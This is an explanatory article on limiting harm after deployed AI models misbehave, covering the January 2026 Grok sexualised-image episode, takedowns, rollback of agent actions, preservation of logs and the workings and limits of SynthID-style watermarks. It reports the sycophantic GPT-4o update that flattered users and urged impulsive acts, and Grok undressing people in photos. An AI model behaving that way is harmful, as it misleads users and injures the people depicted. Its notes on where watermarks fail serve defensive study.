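# Retracting and tracing AI-generated content after a deployed model misbehaves

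## What can still be done once a model's output is public

Remediation of AI-generated content means limiting and repairing harm after an AI system in public use has released something such as an abusive image, a falsehood about a real person, or an email that nobody authorised. Prevention is the earlier work a company does to keep a model from misbehaving at all. A company can often switch off its model quickly, but it cannot withdraw what the model has already released, because other people and companies hold the copies.

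In January 2026, sexualised images made by Grok stayed public even after its image feature was restricted. Grok is the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X, and users had been telling it to undress people in photographs. The feature produced 4.6 million images over 11 days. From a random sample of 20,000, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that about three million were sexualised, or roughly 190 a minute, as The Independent reported. The New York Times (2026) counted only images of women and arrived at 1.8 million, which it called a conservative figure. The company limited the feature to paying users on January 9 and added technical barriers against undressing people on January 14. A day later, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, 29 percent of the sexualised images of children in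 the Center's sample were still accessible on X. That percentage probably rests on only about a hundred images, since the Center estimated that 23,000 of the 4.6 million were sexualised images of children.

The provider is the company that develops a model or AI system and offers it to others. The deployer is the person or organisation that puts the system to use. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines these roles in nearly the same way, but does not count people who use AI privately as deployers. An agent is an AI system that acts through tools such as a mailbox or a file system. Its deployer is also called the operator, a term the Act uses more broadly to include providers, importers and others. A platform is a service that hosts what others upload. The provider and the platform are usually unconnected businesses, but xAI both provides the model and runs the platform.

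### Five jobs and who controls them

People tend to speak of "taking it down" as if that were one task. There are five, and different parties control them.

| Job | Who controls it | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the source | Provider; deployer, for its own system | Everything already released |
| Tracing copies | Provider, platforms, investigators | The copies |
| Removing copies | Platform, search engine, archive, anyone holding a file | Copies nobody has found |
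| Undoing effects | Operator and the owners of the affected systems | What outsiders have seen or done since |
| Correcting beliefs | Whoever publishes the correction and, in the end, the reader | Copies that travel without the correction |

A provider can stop a model from producing more bad output without shutting it down. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists milder measures that can be combined: blocking particular users, limiting how often they can call the model, filtering outputs or disabling a feature, and forbidding certain uses. All of these depend on the provider controlling access. Once a company has released a model for anyone to download, the restrictions are largely unenforceable, and there are copies of the model as well as of its output.

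Deleting posts is no substitute for fixing the model. Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction* argues that deletion deals with single outputs while the model keeps producing more, so moderators' work grows with the volume. A company can just as easily make the opposite mistake of fixing the model, announcing the fix, and leaving the old images up, as the January figures illustrate.

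Tracing depends on provenance, the information about where content came from and how it has changed. A watermark is a statistical pattern in the content itself, which a detector with the right key can find. A content credential is a cryptographically signed record of origin attached to the file. The standard for it is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) treats both as foundations for establishing origin. A perceptual hash, or fingerprint, is used to check whether two pictures are the same, not where they came from. It is a short code computed from an image or video that stays nearly constant when someone resizes or compresses the file. A detector's false positive rate is the share of unmarked or unrelated items that it wrongly flags. At millions of uploads a day, even a small rate means that many files are wrongly flagged.

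A takedown is the removal of content by the platform that hosts it. De-indexing is narrower, since a search engine drops a page from its results but the page stays online. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that most platforms handle AI-generated material under their ordinary rules for user posts. This puts the responsibility on the user who made or shared the material, so a complaint tends to involve the victim, the poster and the platform, but not the model's provider.

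Beliefs are the hardest to correct, partly because a falsehood can keep spreading without the original output. Haber (2026), in *The Invisible Ripple Effect*, describes AI-invented citations that professionals then used in government reports, peer-reviewed articles and court filings. Deleting the chat where such a citation first appeared would not remove it from those documents. *When Generated Information Returns* (2026) studies a similar process in experiments where false details from generated text come back through later articles, sometimes with a hedge or beside a correction. The experiments trace how such text comes about but do not measure what readers end up believing.

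*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,060 AI incidents from a public repository, using a language model for most of the classification. In 51 percent of them, the responsible party made a public statement. In 11 percent someone removed content or recalled a product, and in 4 percent someone discontinued a product or feature. The 11 percent includes product recalls, such as one by Tesla, so the recorded share for removing outputs is even lower, though news reports will have missed some quiet removals. Only 29 percent of the incidents involved action by more than one kind of party, which is a poor sign for retracting and tracing outputs, since no party can do that alone.

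### The path of one image

Take an invented case. A man uploads a photograph of a colleague to an image generator and gets back a fake nude of her.

At this point the picture exists on the provider's servers and on the man's computer. The provider can save the log entry and compute a perceptual hash of the picture, provided it does so before deleting anything. It can also delete its own copy, suspend his account and block similar requests. It can't delete the file on his computer. A provider also may not delete the images it controls. *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported in June that such images were still on Grok's own service.

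Once a user posts a generated image on a social network, the platform decides what happens to the public copy. The model's provider can only report the post, as any member of the public could, unless it belongs to the same business as the platform, as xAI does with X. The platform has to delete both the post and the image file behind it. Engadget reported that images from removed posts on X still opened for anyone who had the direct address.

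If someone saves an AI-generated image, crops it and uploads it to a forum in another country, taking down the original post doesn't remove the copy. The provider can give the forum the image's fingerprint or a detector for its watermark, but these help only if the forum uses them.

Then a search engine reads the forum and stores a record linking the woman's name to the page. The provider has no control over that record, and the forum has only partial control, because deleting the page does not delete the search engine's entry for it. Tech Times UK's *Deepfake Porn Targets 138 EU Women Politicians* (2026) reports that the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation found 47 records from one deepfake site in Google's index more than a month after authorities had seized the domain. The records did not appear in an ordinary Google search, so few people would have seen them, but they still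 linked named politicians to the site.

Before the forum acts, a web archive saves the page and serves it from its own address. The provider can ask the archive to remove the copy. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) describes an unusually careful cleanup that shows the limits of such requests. Researchers planted harmless invented posts to see whether AI search services would cite them. Afterwards they logged the address and status of every post, added disclaimers wherever they could still edit, questioned ten AI search services again and sent deletion requests. They recorded which addresses still worked instead of assuming the posts were gone, and stated that checking AI answers does not prove erasure from caches, mirrors or archives. The researchers also had a complete list of what they had published, which the woman in the photograph does not have.

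Finally, someone takes a screenshot and sends it to a private group. The screenshot is a new file without the original's signed record, and hosts may never see it posted publicly. Screenshots also kept Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 in circulation after their deletion. At this stage, the provider can only refuse to make the picture again and recognise it if somebody uploads it to the provider's own service.

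### Outputs and agent actions

Everything on that path was an output, meaning text, an image, audio, video or code that a model produces. Outputs do damage by spreading. An agent action is a change that an AI system makes through a tool, such as deleting a file, sending an email or publishing a post, and it can do damage even if nothing is copied. If an agent wipes a customer database, there are no copies to find online, and the remedy depends on whether anyone can restore the data.

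A rollback returns a system to an earlier recorded state. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: someone recorded the earlier state in full, the party restoring it can already write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. A wiped database with a good backup can meet all three. A log of what the agent did may meet only the first. A public post fails the third as soon as an outsider reads it, however quickly the operator deletes it.

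Publishing or emailing something is an action that also releases an output. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) gives the example of a code repository that its owner can roll back while a message the agent sent stays public. Designers of agent software have started to build in this distinction between what can be rolled back and what stays public. *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents, has a separate category for effects where the software can restore the agent's own state but others may already have seen the result. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, distinguishes between reverting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task, and reversing an outside effect such as a payment. The ability to reverse outside effects was the rarest of the three.

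Restoring an old version of a file can itself cause harm. If a colleague has edited the file since the agent did, the colleague's work is lost too, as Waghmare and Sufi point out. When an action can't be reversed, it can still be offset by a compensating action, such as a refund or a correction. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) gives physical harm by a robot as a case for compensation, or for preventing the action altogether. It also cautions that if rollback is too easy, developers and users might supervise their agents less because somebody else bears the consequences of mistakes. One answer it suggests is to make users pay for the rollback service through premiums or deductibles, as with insurance.

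### The comparison with a product recall

*Recall*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways, defines a recall in EU product safety law as a measure to get back a product that consumers already have. The EU AI Act defines recall as getting an AI system back from deployers, taking it out of service or disabling its use, and withdrawal as keeping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Because both of the Act's definitions cover the system and not its outputs, a provider could complete a recall and leave every image the system ever made online.

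Physical recalls are still a useful comparison because they fall well short of complete. *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (Williams, 2018) uses US Consumer Product Safety Commission figures to show that firms had corrected 65 percent of the units in 865 closed cases, including stock still held by manufacturers and shops. For children's products recalled in 2022, the nonprofit Kids In Danger found that only 22 percent had been successfully returned, repaired or destroyed, WHIO-TV reported. Some of the shortfall may be harmless, since people throw cheap goods away without telling anyone. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, has criticised the Commission for relying on the correction rate alone.

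Removing an image differs from recalling a product because people can copy the image and pass it on. A pram manufacturer knows how many faulty prams it sold, so it can calculate a recall rate such as 65 percent. The total number of copies of an image is unknown and can rise during removal, so a platform's report that it deleted 10,000 copies doesn't show what fraction it removed. One surviving file is also enough for the copying to start again. Pram owners have a reason to cooperate with a recall because they want a safe pram or a refund, whereas someone who has an abusive image usually wants to keep it, and the harm falls on another person.

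Williams reports that recalls work best when the firm contacts buyers directly, and this lesson also applies to AI output when the recipients are known. If an agent sends a false email to 400 customers, its operator has their addresses and can send each of them a correction. The operator can't do this for a false post because nobody has a list of the people who read it.

### The order of work

The first step is to stop the source, since every further output adds copies. Responders also need to save evidence in those first hours, because the quickest way to stop something is often to delete it, which may also delete the prompt, the account details and the original file. Tracing relies on that evidence and needs to begin before removal is complete, because a deleted post can no longer lead anyone to its source. Takedown requests come next, followed by blocking re-uploads and then dealing with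 search results and archives, where the copies are older and the holders further from the original incident.

Undoing an agent's actions should happen alongside the other steps, because each hour that people keep working in a damaged system adds changes that a rollback could destroy. Correcting the record usually comes last because a correction has to state what was false and whom it reached, which takes time to establish. But a dangerous falsehood, such as a wrong drug dose, needs an immediate correction, even if it is incomplete.

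This order comes from practical reasoning. *AI-Generated Content in Cross-Domain Applications* (2025) notes that hardly any evaluations test how provenance, detection and the timing of intervention together affect audiences, so most knowledge about remediation covers individual steps.

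## The first hours: stopping the source and keeping the evidence

A provider that learns its model is producing abuse or falsehoods has to decide how much of the service to switch off. Switching off too little lets the output continue, while switching off everything hurts customers who did nothing wrong. In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues set out five options, drawing on how security teams respond to computer break-ins. The options also apply to a fake nude or an invented quotation, but the thresholds for acting don't, because those were meant for catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone design a pathogen.

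| Measure | When it suits | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Block users, or admit only approved ones | A few identifiable accounts cause the harm | The provider often can't identify people who reach the model through another company's app |
| Limit volume | The harm depends on scale, as with mass-produced misinformation | Heavy legitimate users lose service, and the harm continues more slowly |
| Restrict a feature | The fault lies in one ability, such as editing photographs of people | Everyone loses the feature, or a filter lets some bad output through |
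| Prohibit a use | The model fails at one high-stakes task and works elsewhere | The provider has to know what its customers do and penalise those who break the rule |
| Shut the model down | The fault is widespread, or people keep getting round narrower measures | Products built on the model stop working |

In January 2026, X first limited who could use Grok's image feature and then limited the feature itself, but Engadget reported that the standalone Grok app was still undressing people in images afterwards. People can usually reach a model in several ways, such as through an app, a website or another company's product. A fix to one of these can look complete to the staff who made it, so the way to check is to send the same forbidden request through all of them.

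Shutting down a model becomes more disruptive the longer it has been in use. Microsoft withdrew its abusive chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, which made things up, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues note that few products depended on either by then. If an emergency service relies on a model, people could die if it is suddenly shut down. They advise agreeing in advance on a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or a human operator, and writing the provider's right to interrupt service into the contract. They also want companies to decide beforehand who may shut a model down, and cite Toyota's assembly lines, where any worker can stop production. For an agent, the quickest measure is usually to revoke its access to accounts and tools.

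### What restoring an older model leaves behind

A provider can often avoid a shutdown by restoring an earlier version of the model. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. The company began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday its staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they were trying not to break anything else. It made sense to apply a fast partial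 fix before the slower full one. OpenAI handled detection less well. The update had performed well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users, and the company released it even though some of its expert testers had said the model felt slightly off.

The rollback replaced the model, but its answers from the previous five days stayed in users' chat histories, and OpenAI describes no attempt to find or correct them. If a user continued one of those conversations, the restored model received the flattering replies as context. OpenAI acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, so someone the model encouraged to quit a job on Saturday could have quit by Monday. OpenAI hosts the conversations, so it could have put a notice in the affected ones, though separating dangerous encouragement from ordinary compliments would have been hard.

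### What to save, and how long there is to save it

Some ways of stopping a model destroy evidence. The most extreme shutdown option that O'Brien and colleagues list is decommissioning, in which a company may delete the model and its data. If the company deletes them on the first day, it can no longer find out what the model produced or for whom.

For each harmful output, responders should save the original file, not just a screenshot. They also need the prompt (including any photograph the user uploaded), the account, the time and time zone, and the public address if someone posted the output. Once a post is gone, its address may be the only way to find pages that linked to it or archives that saved it.

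The log should also identify the exact model version and system instructions in use. During the GPT-4o episode, ChatGPT ran the faulty model with its original instructions, then the faulty model with new instructions, and then the older model, overlapping as each change rolled out. Investigators could not tell these three configurations apart from a log that recorded only "GPT-4o". Keeping a private copy of the faulty version lets investigators rerun the same prompts later.

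Records of what the model produced may not last long. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the company normally erases deleted chats within 30 days. It also removes inputs and outputs after 30 days from the logs of its API, which other companies' software uses to access the model. Some business customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which OpenAI never stores their prompts or answers. If one of those customers runs a chatbot that defames somebody, the only record is whatever the customer kept. So one of the first instructions in an incident should be to suspend routine deletion of records from the affected period. Lawyers call this a legal hold when it serves a court case.

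### When one duty is to delete and another is to keep

A hold can conflict with a promise or legal duty to delete data. The best-documented example is a copyright case in which The New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI and wanted its logs to show how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. In January 2025 the magistrate judge refused to order OpenAI to keep everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI made no commitment. On May 13 the judge ordered it to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on, even when a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

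OpenAI (2025) objected in a letter the next day that the order made it disregard legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people. At a hearing two weeks later, Wang said repeatedly that the order was temporary and that the data would stay out of public view, according to Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most API traffic, but not the Enterprise and Edu versions or customers with zero data retention. OpenAI stored the chats in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could open.

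The two sides later negotiated an end to this duty, and the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) released OpenAI from it as of September 26, 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep saving logs from accounts linked to websites the publishers had named. This much narrower hold is a better model for an ordinary incident, where a provider can usually identify the relevant accounts and dates.

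An order to keep logs does not guarantee that they survive. In a July 2026 motion asking the court to punish OpenAI, News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that it went on deleting chats after the May order. The parties had chosen a sample of 20 million chats. The plaintiffs say that more than a million of these, about 5 percent, disappeared before OpenAI handed the sample over, and that OpenAI substituted others. These are one side's claims, and OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* describes the publishers' demands as an invasion of users' privacy. An investigator can avoid this risk by copying the selected records to a protected store on the day they are selected.

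Logs from before a repair need special care because the repaired system no longer behaves the same way. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that in March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it had a filter against reproducing copyrighted books and articles.

Child sexual abuse material has its own rules because a company cannot keep such images just in case they prove useful. Under US federal law, a provider that learns of apparent abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children's CyberTipline. U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022) treats each completed report as a request to preserve its contents. The provider must also keep other reasonably accessible files that may give context about the material or the person involved. It must store all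 of this securely and limit access to staff who need it to comply. The law protects companies from most lawsuits and criminal charges over this reporting and storage, unless they commit misconduct.

Providers used to have to keep the material for 90 days. The U.S. *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024) extended this to one year and allows providers to keep the material longer to fight child exploitation. The act also raised the maximum fine for a first knowing and wilful failure to report from $150,000 to $850,000 for services with 100 million or more monthly users, and to $600,000 for smaller ones.

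These rules and the OpenAI order both depend on the difference between removing content from public view and destroying it. A provider can remove the content at once while keeping one locked copy. This is hard on the victim, whose image still exists somewhere, so the hold needs an end date and a named person responsible for the final deletion.

### Estimating how many outputs were harmful

Before anyone can search for the bad outputs, they need a rough idea of how many there are. A random sample from the logs gives a better estimate than complaints do, because most people who receive a harmful output never report it, and some of them requested it.

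In an invented example, a software change at 9 a.m. on Monday disables an image generator's filter against sexual images of real people, and engineers repair it at 5 p.m. on Wednesday. The fault window is 56 hours. It should start with the change, not the first complaint, and end when every way of accessing the model is safe. The logs show 200,000 images from that window. Staff review a random sample of 1,000 and judge 30 to be harmful.

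The harmful share in the sample is 3 percent, which suggests 6,000 harmful images in total. The usual 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the harmful share in the sample and n is the number of images sampled. Here the margin is about 1.1 percentage points, so the plausible range is roughly 3,900 to 8,100 images. Halving the margin would take four times as many checks. The formula is unreliable when the sample contains very few harmful images. If staff had found none in 1,000, the true share could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, or 600 images.

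Missing logs can distort an estimate more than a small sample does. Suppose users had already deleted 10,000 of the 200,000 records. The sample would then describe only the remaining 190,000. Users have a reason to delete content they shouldn't have made. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported that the district judge in the OpenAI case drew a similar inference when he upheld the preservation order in June 2025, reasoning that some users might want to delete chats because they were infringing copyright. If 30 percent of the 10,000 missing images were harmful, they would add 3,000 to the total, which is more than the margin of error from sampling.

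The Grok figures from January 2026 are a large-scale example of this method. The Center for Countering Digital Hate classed 12,995 of its 20,000 sampled images as sexualised, or 65 percent, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The formula above gives a margin of about 0.7 percentage points, or some 30,000 images on an estimate of three million. The estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is much less precise because, as The New York Times reported, it rests on 101 images in the sample. The same formula gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

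The Center's count of three million had a margin of error of 30,000, yet it was far higher than The New York Times's count of 1.8 million. The two counts covered different dates and different kinds of image, and both relied on software for much of the sorting. The Center used AI assistance to analyse its sample. The Times ran two AI models over 525,000 images that Grok had posted in the first week of January. One picked out images of women and the other classified those as sexual or not, and then people checked a selection by hand. The margin of error covers only chance variation in sampling, not sorting mistakes or disagreements about what counts as sexualised. A written definition helps with both, as does having two people judge the same images separately and record how often they differ.

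An estimate gives the number of harmful outputs without identifying them. To get a list, the provider has to run a classifier over all 200,000 images. Suppose the classifier catches 90 percent of harmful images and has a false positive rate of 2 percent. If there are 6,000 harmful images, it finds 5,400 and misses 600. It also wrongly flags 3,880 of the 194,000 harmless ones, so about two in five flagged images are mistakes. Reviewers have to check the flagged images before the provider suspends accounts or asks platforms to remove anything. The sample used for the estimate also provides a check on the search. If reviewers confirm only 2,000 harmful images when the sample implied at least 3,900, the classifier is probably missing a large share of them.

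## Reading a watermark in text, images and sound

A provider's logs record what its model produced but not where the copies went. If a moderator finds a suspicious paragraph or picture on another company's site, its web address doesn't link it to a log entry. A watermark can link it, because the pattern is in the words or pixels and is copied with them. The best-documented watermarks are Google DeepMind's SynthID family, which has one method for text and another for images.

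### How a model hides a pattern in its word choices

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and picks one at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, gives an example in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). After "The weather today was cold and", the model could reasonably continue with "overcast" or "grey", and a random number determines which one it picks. A text watermark replaces that random number with one that somebody holding a secret key can recompute later.

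Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, set out how SynthID-Text does this:

1. The software combines the last four tokens with the secret key to produce a number called the seed. The same four tokens and the same key always give the same seed.
2. The seed gives every token in the vocabulary a row of scores, each 0 or 1, as if by tossing a coin. There is one score for each round of a knockout tournament.
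3. The model draws candidates for the next word from its usual probabilities. A likely word may enter several times and an unlikely one not at all. A three-round tournament needs eight candidates.
4. The candidates meet in random pairs. In the first round, the one with the higher first score wins, and chance settles ties. The winners meet in the second round and compare their second scores, and so on.
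5. The last candidate left becomes the next word, and the software starts again with a new seed.

If "overcast" has a first-round score of 1 and "grey" has 0, "overcast" wins every first-round match between them. If the four preceding words were different, the scores could be reversed. Across all seeds, the scores favour each word equally often, so on average the model uses "grey" as often as it would without the watermark. This holds when two candidates compete in each match, as in Google's chatbot Gemini. Matches with more candidates leave a stronger mark but change how often the model uses particular words.

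Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. Running every round literally would require more than a billion candidates for each word, so they also give a faster calculation. On a small Google model, the watermark increased the time per token by 0.57 percent, from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds.

The detector needs the text and the key but not the model. For each word, it recomputes the seed from the four words before it and looks up the scores of the word that actually appears. It then averages all the scores:

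Score = (1 / mT) × Σₜ Σₗ gₗ(xₜ, rₜ)

T is the number of words, m is the number of rounds, and gₗ(xₜ, rₜ) is the score of word xₜ in round l under seed rₜ. A human writer doesn't know the scores, so human text averages about 0.5. Watermarked text averages slightly more, because tournament winners tend to have scores of 1.

The size of the excess depends on how much choice the model had. In a first-round match between two different words, the winner has a 1 three times out of four, because it has a 0 only when both words do. If the same word fills both places, the winner has a 1 only half the time. The expected first-round score is therefore 0.625 when the model gives "overcast" and "grey" a 50 percent chance each, and 0.505 when it gives one word a 99 percent chance. Later rounds add less because the earlier ones have reduced the variety, so the average over 30 rounds is much closer to 0.5.

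### How much text the detector needs

In an invented example, a model chooses all 200 words of a passage, and each word counts as one token. With 30 rounds per token, the detector averages 6,000 scores and gets 0.52. If the scores were coin tosses, the average would vary around 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.5/√6,000, or about 0.0065. The passage is therefore about 3.1 standard deviations above chance. Unmarked text would score that high about once in 1,000 passages.

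A 50-word passage provides only 1,500 scores, which raises the standard deviation to about 0.013. The same average of 0.52 is then only about 1.5 standard deviations above chance, and about six in 100 unmarked passages would score at least that high. Both calculations assume that the scores are independent. Repeated phrases break this assumption because the same run of words produces the same scores each time, so a text full of boilerplate provides less evidence than a varied text of the same length.

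The detector needs a threshold to give a yes or no. For a false positive rate of 1 percent, the threshold is an average of about 0.515 for 200 words and 0.530 for 50. Averages also vary among watermarked passages. If the watermark produces an average of 0.52 in the long run, about 78 percent of 200-word passages would exceed the threshold, but only about 22 percent of 50-word passages would.

According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, OpenAI's watermark detection caught about 80 percent of 200-token passages at a 1 percent false positive target. A detector can also decline to judge unclear cases. Dathathri and colleagues used this option to catch 95 percent of marked texts with 1 percent false positives among the texts the detector did judge. Declining to judge is better than guessing when a positive result could lead to somebody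 losing their account.

Google also tested whether the watermark made Gemini's answers worse. It sent a random share of real queries to a watermarked version of the model and an equivalent number to the unwatermarked version, then compared users' ratings across about 20 million responses. With the watermark, the thumbs-up rate was 0.01 percent higher and the thumbs-down rate 0.02 percent lower. Neither difference was statistically significant. Google calculated both rates from the ratings it received, and users don't rate every answer, so the evidence is weaker than the 20 million figure suggests.

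In a smaller controlled test, raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions and found no significant difference in grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. But Dathathri and colleagues report that watermarking makes a model's answers to the same prompt somewhat less varied. The live test measured only quality, so it doesn't show how often the detector is right about text in circulation.

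### Marks in images and sound

Google marks text while the model writes it but marks images after they are finished, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024). Changing a word in a finished sentence can change its meaning, but software can slightly alter thousands of pixels without anyone noticing.

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes two neural networks, an encoder that marks a finished picture by making small changes to it and a decoder that judges whether any given picture carries the mark. Google trains them on pictures that it has compressed, cropped or otherwise altered, so that the decoder learns to recognise the mark despite these alterations. The encoder works on pictures from any image model, so Google can use one system for all its products. Google had used it to mark more than ten billion images and video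 frames by the time of the paper.

The encoder changes a finished picture, so it can spoil the picture. Logos, pixel art and black-and-white images are especially difficult because they have little detail to hide the changes in. Google asked people to look for flaws in marked and unmarked pictures without telling them which were marked, and it treated the mark as invisible if flaws were about equally common in both.

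Gowal and colleagues tested how well the mark survives ordinary handling, using a version that Google supplies to partners. They marked 10,000 photographs and applied 30 everyday changes, including compression, rotation, filters and added text. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, the detector recognised 99.98 percent of the marked images when the strength of the changes varied at random, and 99.72 percent when every change was at its strongest. The best rival method recognised about 91 and 83 percent. These are Google's tests of its own product, and they don't cover determined attempts to remove the mark. Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible.

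An image watermark can also carry a message, which is 136 bits long in this version. When several companies use the same watermarking service, the message can identify which of them made the picture. Reading the message is harder than detecting the mark. After random changes to the images, the decoder got 99.6 percent of individual bits right. If the errors were spread evenly, it would read all 136 bits correctly in only about 57 percent of images. The real share is probably higher, because errors are likely concentrated in the most heavily altered pictures, and designers can build in redundancy.

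For audio and video, the encoder can work on the first part while the model is still generating the rest. Gowal and colleagues say that their lessons about deployment also apply to audio, but they tested robustness on images, so the 99.98 percent figure does not cover a voice clip replayed through a phone.

A provider also has to keep its old detectors working. It can improve a decoder at any time, but it can't change the marks in pictures that people have already downloaded. If it introduces a new encoder and retires the old decoder, it can no longer recognise its earlier output. It has to keep its old keys for text watermarks for the same reason.

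### Which companies mark what

Companies added most of these marks in 2026, as the EU AI Act's requirement to make generated content identifiable took effect on August 2. Google started earlier. It announced its image watermark in 2023 and was using the text version in Gemini by 2024.

OpenAI adopted SynthID for images in May 2026 and for audio in July, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). For text, it built its own system, textGrain. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that textGrain "matched or exceeded" other approaches, including SynthID's. But OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations.

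Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text. It announced the watermark in August 2026 for new Claude models and has since added it to several older ones, listed in its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. The French company Mistral followed on December 2. Its *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency* explains that marking is always on in its assistant, Vibe, including for the other companies' models it offers.

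| Company | What carries a watermark | Where coverage is incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Images, video and Gemini's text | Gemini text from before the 2024 launch |
| OpenAI | Images since May 2026, audio since July, text since October | ChatGPT text outside the EU; text from API customers who haven't opted in |
| Anthropic | Claude's text, worldwide | Some older models; image files carry a content credential instead |
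| Mistral | Text in Vibe since December 2026 | Its API and its developer platform, Studio, where marking is off by default |

The gaps for developers matter because many people use a model through another company's app. If a shop builds its chatbot on Mistral's API and leaves marking off, the chatbot's false statements carry no mark. Marking is harder still to ensure for models that anyone can download. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to make everyone who runs such a model apply a watermark.

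### Checking one post and scanning a million

A detector that works well on one suspicious post can be nearly useless for searching a whole platform. Suppose a platform scans 1,000,000 posts, of which 1,000 carry a provider's watermark. The detector catches 90 percent of marked posts (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1 percent of unmarked posts (its false positive rate). It would flag 900 marked posts and 9,990 unmarked ones, so only about one flag in 12 would be correct.

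Now suppose investigators use the same detector on 100 posts that victims have reported, and half of them are marked. It flags 45 of the 50 marked posts and, on average, 0.5 of the 50 unmarked ones, so about 99 percent of its flags are right. Its flags are more reliable here only because the reports have already filtered out nearly all the unrelated posts.

Making the detector stricter helps less than one might expect:

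| What the detector checks | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 posts, 1,000 marked | 90% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| The same number of 200-word texts, with a stricter threshold | 50% | 0.1% | 500 | 999 | 33% |
| The same number of images, at Google's published rates | 99.98% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 999 | 50% |
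| 100 reported posts, 50 marked | 90% | 1% | 45 | 0.5 | 99% |

The second row uses the invented text watermark from earlier, with its long-run average of 0.52. Cutting the false positive rate from 1 to 0.1 percent reduces the share of marked passages the detector catches from 78 to about 50 percent. The image detector in the third row misses almost no marked images, but half its flags are wrong because marked images are rare in this example. If a tenth of the images were marked, more than 99 percent of its flags would be right.

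Gowal and colleagues expect detectors to check most of the content shared on the web, so they care most about false positive rates far below 1 percent. They suggest combining the watermark with a fingerprint, and accepting a picture as the provider's only if it carries the right mark and matches a stored copy. If the fingerprint test wrongly passes 1 percent of pictures, and its mistakes are unrelated to the watermark test's, 9,990 false flags fall to about 100. Fingerprint searches make more mistakes as the database grows, but after an incident the provider can keep the database small by including only the harmful outputs.

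A fingerprint search can also target harmful items, which even a perfect watermark detector could not do, because the watermark is the same on a birthday card and a fake nude. If 3 percent of the 900 correctly flagged posts were harmful, reviewers would be looking for 27 posts among 10,890 flags. A watermark is therefore more useful for confirming where a reported item came from than for finding harmful items.

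### Where the mark fails in a cleanup

Many texts that cause trouble are short. A 280-character insult or false accusation is roughly 50 words, and the hypothetical detector above would catch only about a fifth of such posts. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* explains that the EU's code of practice exempts text under 200 tokens from watermarking.

Factual text is also hard to watermark, because the model has less choice of words. Anthropic gives the example of Isaac Newton's *Principia Mathematica*. Once the model has written "Principia", only "Mathematica" is correct, so there is no choice left to carry the watermark. Computer code carries a weaker watermark for the same reason, although its comments allow more freedom.

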